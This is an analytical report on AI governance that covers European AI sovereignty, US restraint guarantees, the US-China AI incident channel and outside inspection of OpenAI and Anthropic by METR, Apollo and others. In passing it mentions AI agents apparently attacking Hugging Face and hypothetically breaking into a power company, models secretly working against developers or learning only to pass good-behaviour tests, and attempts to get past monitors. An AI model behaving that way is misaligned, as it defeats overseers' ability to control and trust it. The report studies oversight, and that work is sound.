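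A European government may even find that Chinese companies give it a firmer assurance than American ones that it can keep using a model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released the weights of many of their models, and nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy running in a European data centre. But the developer also cannot withdraw that copy or repair its safeguards if someone finds the model dangerous. Anthropic retrained one of Fable 5's filters within weeks of learning of Amazon's discovery. DeepSeek could publish a better version of a flawed model, but users could keep the old one. Choosing an open-weight model therefore gives a European official more protection from Washington's orders but less from misuse of the model.

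European politicians mostly concluded instead that Europe needed its own AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported calls for AI sovereignty from figures as politically distant as Gabriel Attal, the French presidential candidate for Macron's party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. French leaders urged more support for Mistral. Mistral has a worse record on safety promises than Anthropic, but European regulators can fine it, and no US cabinet secretary can shut it down.

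### How the United States could promise restraint

If a state can override its companies, foreign governments also need believable promises from the state. Patell and Guest consider an extreme version of this problem, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling".

They are concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way in every area of power and keep it indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide this, partly because a country would have to be almost certain of surviving retaliation. But a government that believed an American advantage was coming might attack first to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Reassuring such a government would therefore serve American interests. They point out that during the Cold War the United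 States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to favor stability over the capacity to win.

Patell and Guest think credibility is hardest to achieve when everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain the new capabilities. Costly signals are weakest in this case because an aggressive American government would gain so much from domination that it could accept almost any loss while it waited for them. They think credibility might still be achievable, but only with both a great deal of policy work and technical breakthroughs.

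For this reason they add a second approach to costly signals, which they call foreclosure guarantees. These are steps after which the United States would find it very difficult or impossible to trample anyone, whatever its leaders wanted. Their options include:

- Diplomacy.
- Changes to the AI systems, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities.
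- Changes to institutions, including who works with the systems, the internal procedures for using them, special access programmes (the government's most tightly restricted secret projects) and war powers.
- More speculative mechanisms, some of which depend on technology that does not yet exist: escrow, active shields and automatic degradation.

The September court ruling makes it look harder for a company to write protections for foreign sovereignty into a model's specification. A model with those protections would refuse some military tasks, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for supplying a model with built-in refusals. The government could choose such a restriction itself, but an adversary would trust it only if it believed that the military had not also kept an unrestricted version.

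An adversary is easier to reassure if it is uncertain about the threat, as it realistically would be. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to trample others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary would start a preventive war only if it put the chance of being trampled above 20%. In the hardest case, the adversary is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, so it must believe the chance that the United States would abuse it is below 20%. If the adversary instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, it need only put the chance of abuse below 67% (0.2 ÷ 0.3). A promise that nobody fully trusts could then still prevent a war. The promise may also not need to last forever, if the adversary expects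 to catch up.

An adversary can judge a state by its conduct as well as its promises. Patell and Guest cite research showing that a reputation for restraint makes a state's reassurances more believable. In June the US government refused to exempt even Britain from an export order, then relaxed the order within three weeks. A suspicious observer in Beijing will remember the refusal, while a more trusting one might notice that the US government gave up leverage once it had some answers.

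### The US–China dialogue

So far the United States and China have attempted much less. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as moving from opacity to more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

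The US and Chinese accounts of the agreement use different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's foreign ministry referred to AI in both cases. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Trump uses the term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" suggests that the technology is fake. Others use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which don't yet exist. The two names could therefore lead officials to disagree about whether an event counts as an incident under the agreement.

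Before the next summit, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end of the line. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Only Bessent's version, as quoted, contains a limit on weapons. The details of the incident channel were still to be settled, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's report from the same day, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump also rejected any international regulation of AI in a speech at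 the summit.

War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the September agreement is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step by which rivals try to avoid an accidental conflict. It does not limit what either country may develop and has no means of verification or enforcement. The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. But even then the measure can be useful, because other countries can take a rival's decision to stop complying as a warning.

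When two governments have an incident channel, the absence of a call can raise suspicion much more than a call lowers it. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the attack is deliberate. They expect Washington to call and explain after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, since an attacker would like to pass the attack off as an accident. A call should then lower their suspicion only from 20% to about 14%, while no call should raise it to 50%.

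Washington can only call about accidents it knows of. In July OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If American companies noticed only half of such accidents in time, Washington would call after 45% of accidents and still after 60% of deliberate attacks. A call should then raise Chinese officials' estimate of the chance that an attack was deliberate from 20% to 25%. How credible a government is on the hotline therefore depends on how closely its companies monitor their systems. Neither government's account of the agreement addressed this monitoring.

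Trump and Xi both tied much of the relationship between their countries to themselves personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would stay on good terms while both men held power. That assurance expires when either man leaves office, and the US Constitution requires Trump to leave in January 2029.

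## Outside inspection as evidence

A foreign official who trusts neither a chief executive's word nor a president's may still believe an outside inspector. Inspectors can read a company's code and records, question its staff and try to defeat its safeguards, but they can learn only as much as the company's limits on access allow. In deciding how far to believe the findings, others should also consider who chose the inspectors and what they may publish.

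### What an inspector can establish

The easiest thing for an inspector to establish is that a safeguard exists. If a company claims to monitor all its agents, the inspector can compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones. A gap usually suggests a lack of competence, but it also calls integrity into question if the people who made the claim knew about it.

The assessor has to test whether the safeguard works, which is a question of competence. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that two outside groups found faults in OpenAI's internal monitoring in summer 2026 but had not verified the company's repairs. A clean result is strong evidence only after many tests. If an assessor makes 100 independent attempts to get past a monitor and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, because a monitor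 that weak would stop all 100 about one time in 20. Ruling out a success rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failed attempts. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the assessor thought of.

Assessors learn most about a company's integrity by checking whether its decisions followed its written policy. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further after reading a second METR investigation. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of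 AI research. Neither judgement shows that Anthropic knowingly misapplied its policy, since much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. But someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that well-informed outsiders disagreed with it.

None of these findings shows what a company will do under future pressure. The company can switch off a monitor the day after the assessor leaves, or follow its policy this year and rewrite it next year. An assessor who stays on site may see whether managers keep their commitments when a rival launches a product, which would be much better evidence than a test done when the company is under little pressure. Outsiders would still learn of the managers' decision only afterwards. Inspection can also influence that decision, because an opportunistic company gains less from a false promise when outsiders catch more breaches.

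### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. METR and Apollo Research evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce studies how to examine and oversee them, and Goodfire sells tools for interpreting their inner workings. The table combines the agreement terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* with those in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

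| Assessor | What it will test | What it may see | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
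| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

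METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It has also provisionally agreed to a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides have not settled the study's scope.

OpenAI keeps much discretion over the inspection. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with the company. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because it is technically difficult to provide, but it agreed not to hide data simply because they are unfavourable. It also selects the employees Apollo may speak to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

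Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a required test, but Apollo finds no record of this. Apollo may publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not whether it concerned a broken rule or a harmless trade secret.

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. WXPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

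Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the outside team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessment terms the magazine criticises largely match the assessors' own announcements.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. They worked closely with outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack and know what access such work needs, though they may hold a grudge. thezvi notes that OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information with outside collaborators, and worries that remaining staff will now tell assessors less, whether or not the firings were justified.

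thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects will therefore reveal more about the company's competence than about its integrity. A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest to filling the gap, because it would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

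### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has gone further with one assessor, METR. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what it had to remove.

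Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team of independent evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR keeps the team separate, so that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic gives outside assessors three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks.

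The terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

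METR's reviews under other terms show why the right to publish matters. In 2025 METR based a review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review. Readers could not have told from its publication alone whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

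The following month Anthropic used its powers more heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the project began before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it.

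McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would add to the danger METR was studying. But a government that reads the assessment has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, so it needs to know how independent METR is.

### Whether the assessors are independent

The organisations that know enough to assess a frontier lab tend to have close ties to the labs. Olson reported that many of them employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders concerned about existential risk. Sceptics in the industry described similar ties between METR and Anthropic, and called them a "non-starter for competitors".

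Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also houses some lab staff. Gyges argues that the legal standards for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it grants.

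METR replies in part that it takes no payment for assessing risk, though it acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

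METR's record is better evidence of its independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. An assessor anxious to please Anthropic would have softened that verdict. METR's finding in November, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, is weaker evidence. It embarrassed Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown, but investors also learned from it, two weeks before the share sale, that the company's research was speeding up.

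Competing AI companies have accepted METR as an outside evaluator at least once. In early 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR refuses payment but still depends on the labs for access. It cannot study frontier models if the labs shut it out, so it has something to lose by offending them. The labs also choose who assesses them, and the relationship can get close. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. Anthropic holds that evaluators should have no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet one of its assessors, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports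 that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture can survive without that work, but an accountant with a similar tie to a client would have to explain why it did not affect the audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors respond to incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants with a high potential to pollute must hire an outside auditor each year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

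For the rest of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Out of 100 plants, 41 complied but 93 received a clean report. Even if every reported violation was real, a clean report should have raised the regulator's estimate of the chance that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%, so the audits cost money and gave the regulator almost no information.

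The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their characters. The plants then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the cuts because they had the most to fear from the regulator.

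Each change would have an equivalent for AI companies. A government could charge the labs a fee, use it to pay assessors, and draw each lab's assessor from an approved list. It could also send a second team to repeat part of the work without telling the first team which part. These back-checks may be the most useful change for AI, because they would test an assessor's judgement as well as its honesty. The experiment does not show how much each change would achieve alone, since the researchers introduced most of them together.

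Random assignment would achieve less with so few qualified assessors. Choosing by lot among three groups that share funders and former colleagues does little to make the chosen group independent. Central payment would not help much with an assessor like METR, which already refuses fees. The closer equivalent for such an assessor would be guaranteed access, so that a lab could not shut out a critic. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backed a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier labs to admit embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a lab from ending the arrangement, but it would also have to settle who picks the evaluators.

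The plants in Gujarat cleaned up partly because a regulator could punish them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that companies would also need to be required to fix the faults that outside testing of AI finds.

### What the assessors can measure

Gujarat's auditors compared a reading with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the reading. AI assessors have no comparable limit or instrument. Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as nascent, and Cotra's doubts are more persuasive than a rival's because she works for an evaluator. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a test of good behaviour may have learned only to do well on the test. Companies' safety claims are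 also mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

Even measurements of a model's abilities are unstable. METR's (2026) estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR scored the model's attempts. Assessors also run short of time. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and its researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

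Cotra concludes that outside investigators should focus for now on producing evidence and should publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then check their work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators. Publishing the evidence is also a good answer to the independence objection, because readers who can see it have less need to trust the investigators. But this approach fails where companies redact the most, and the November assessment suggests that they will redact the evidence that matters.

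The White House accord gave its signatories until the end of December to hire an auditor, but it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could therefore hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope that left out the largest risks. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably gain business from the standards she recommends. The text of the accord nevertheless shows that her description of the gap is correct.

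Accrediting inspection firms would help more with their independence than with the weak science of measuring AI risks. An accredited firm can prove that it owns no shares in a lab and that it followed its stated method, but the method may miss a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

### Inspection between rivals

A government may accept an auditor that a lab's competitors reject. The lab's home government can question the auditor and order the lab to hand over whatever the auditor could not publish. Competitors can do neither, and they also worry about their own secrets. According to The Indian Express, the labs fear that embedded staff will carry proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator from working inside two labs at once.

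A foreign state has further reasons to doubt an audit. The home government may want its own companies to look safe, and may be able to pressure an auditor under its jurisdiction. If the auditor redacts its reports to protect national security, the foreign state loses the evidence it most wants. It also cannot count on sending its own experts, since the US government's June order cut off even British evaluators. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept METR's assurance that an American lab had slowed down, and the US government would have as little reason to accept a similar assurance from an institute under a Chinese ministry.

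Elon Musk suggested in September that rivals test one another's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI had tried something similar on a small scale the year before. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models, or better. Praise from a competitor is convincing because competitors would usually rather find fault. But each company tested only models the other had already released, so neither had to reveal much. The exercise could not show how either company trained its models or used them internally, which is where a company could hide that it had broken a promise to slow down.

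Hostile states have accepted inspectors under stricter rules. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, and their Soviet and later Russian counterparts did the same in Utah. Both teams checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The Americans could use an X-ray scanner to distinguish banned missiles from a similar permitted one without taking anything apart.

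An AI agreement would need to cover something both sides can measure, such as the computing power used for training, because inspectors can't measure "responsible development." Each side would need inspectors it trusted, which probably means sending its own or using mixed teams. The inspection equipment would have to measure what the two sides had agreed on without exposing model weights or military secrets, and both sides would need to examine it for tampering.

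The inspecting side must also choose where to look. Suppose a country declares 20 data centres and secretly breaks the agreement in one of them. If inspectors visit five at random each month, they have a 25% chance of visiting that one in the first month and an 82% chance within six months. If the host chooses the five, they will probably never find it. OpenAI can select which employees Apollo may interview, which creates the same weakness on a smaller scale.

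Random visits also fail if the cheating happens in a data centre that the country never declared. Each side would need an independent way to look for hidden sites, such as satellite images, electricity use or records of chip sales. Inspectors would also need to find violations quickly, because while a missile missed at Votkinsk was only one extra missile, the owner of a missed AI model may already have made thousands of copies.
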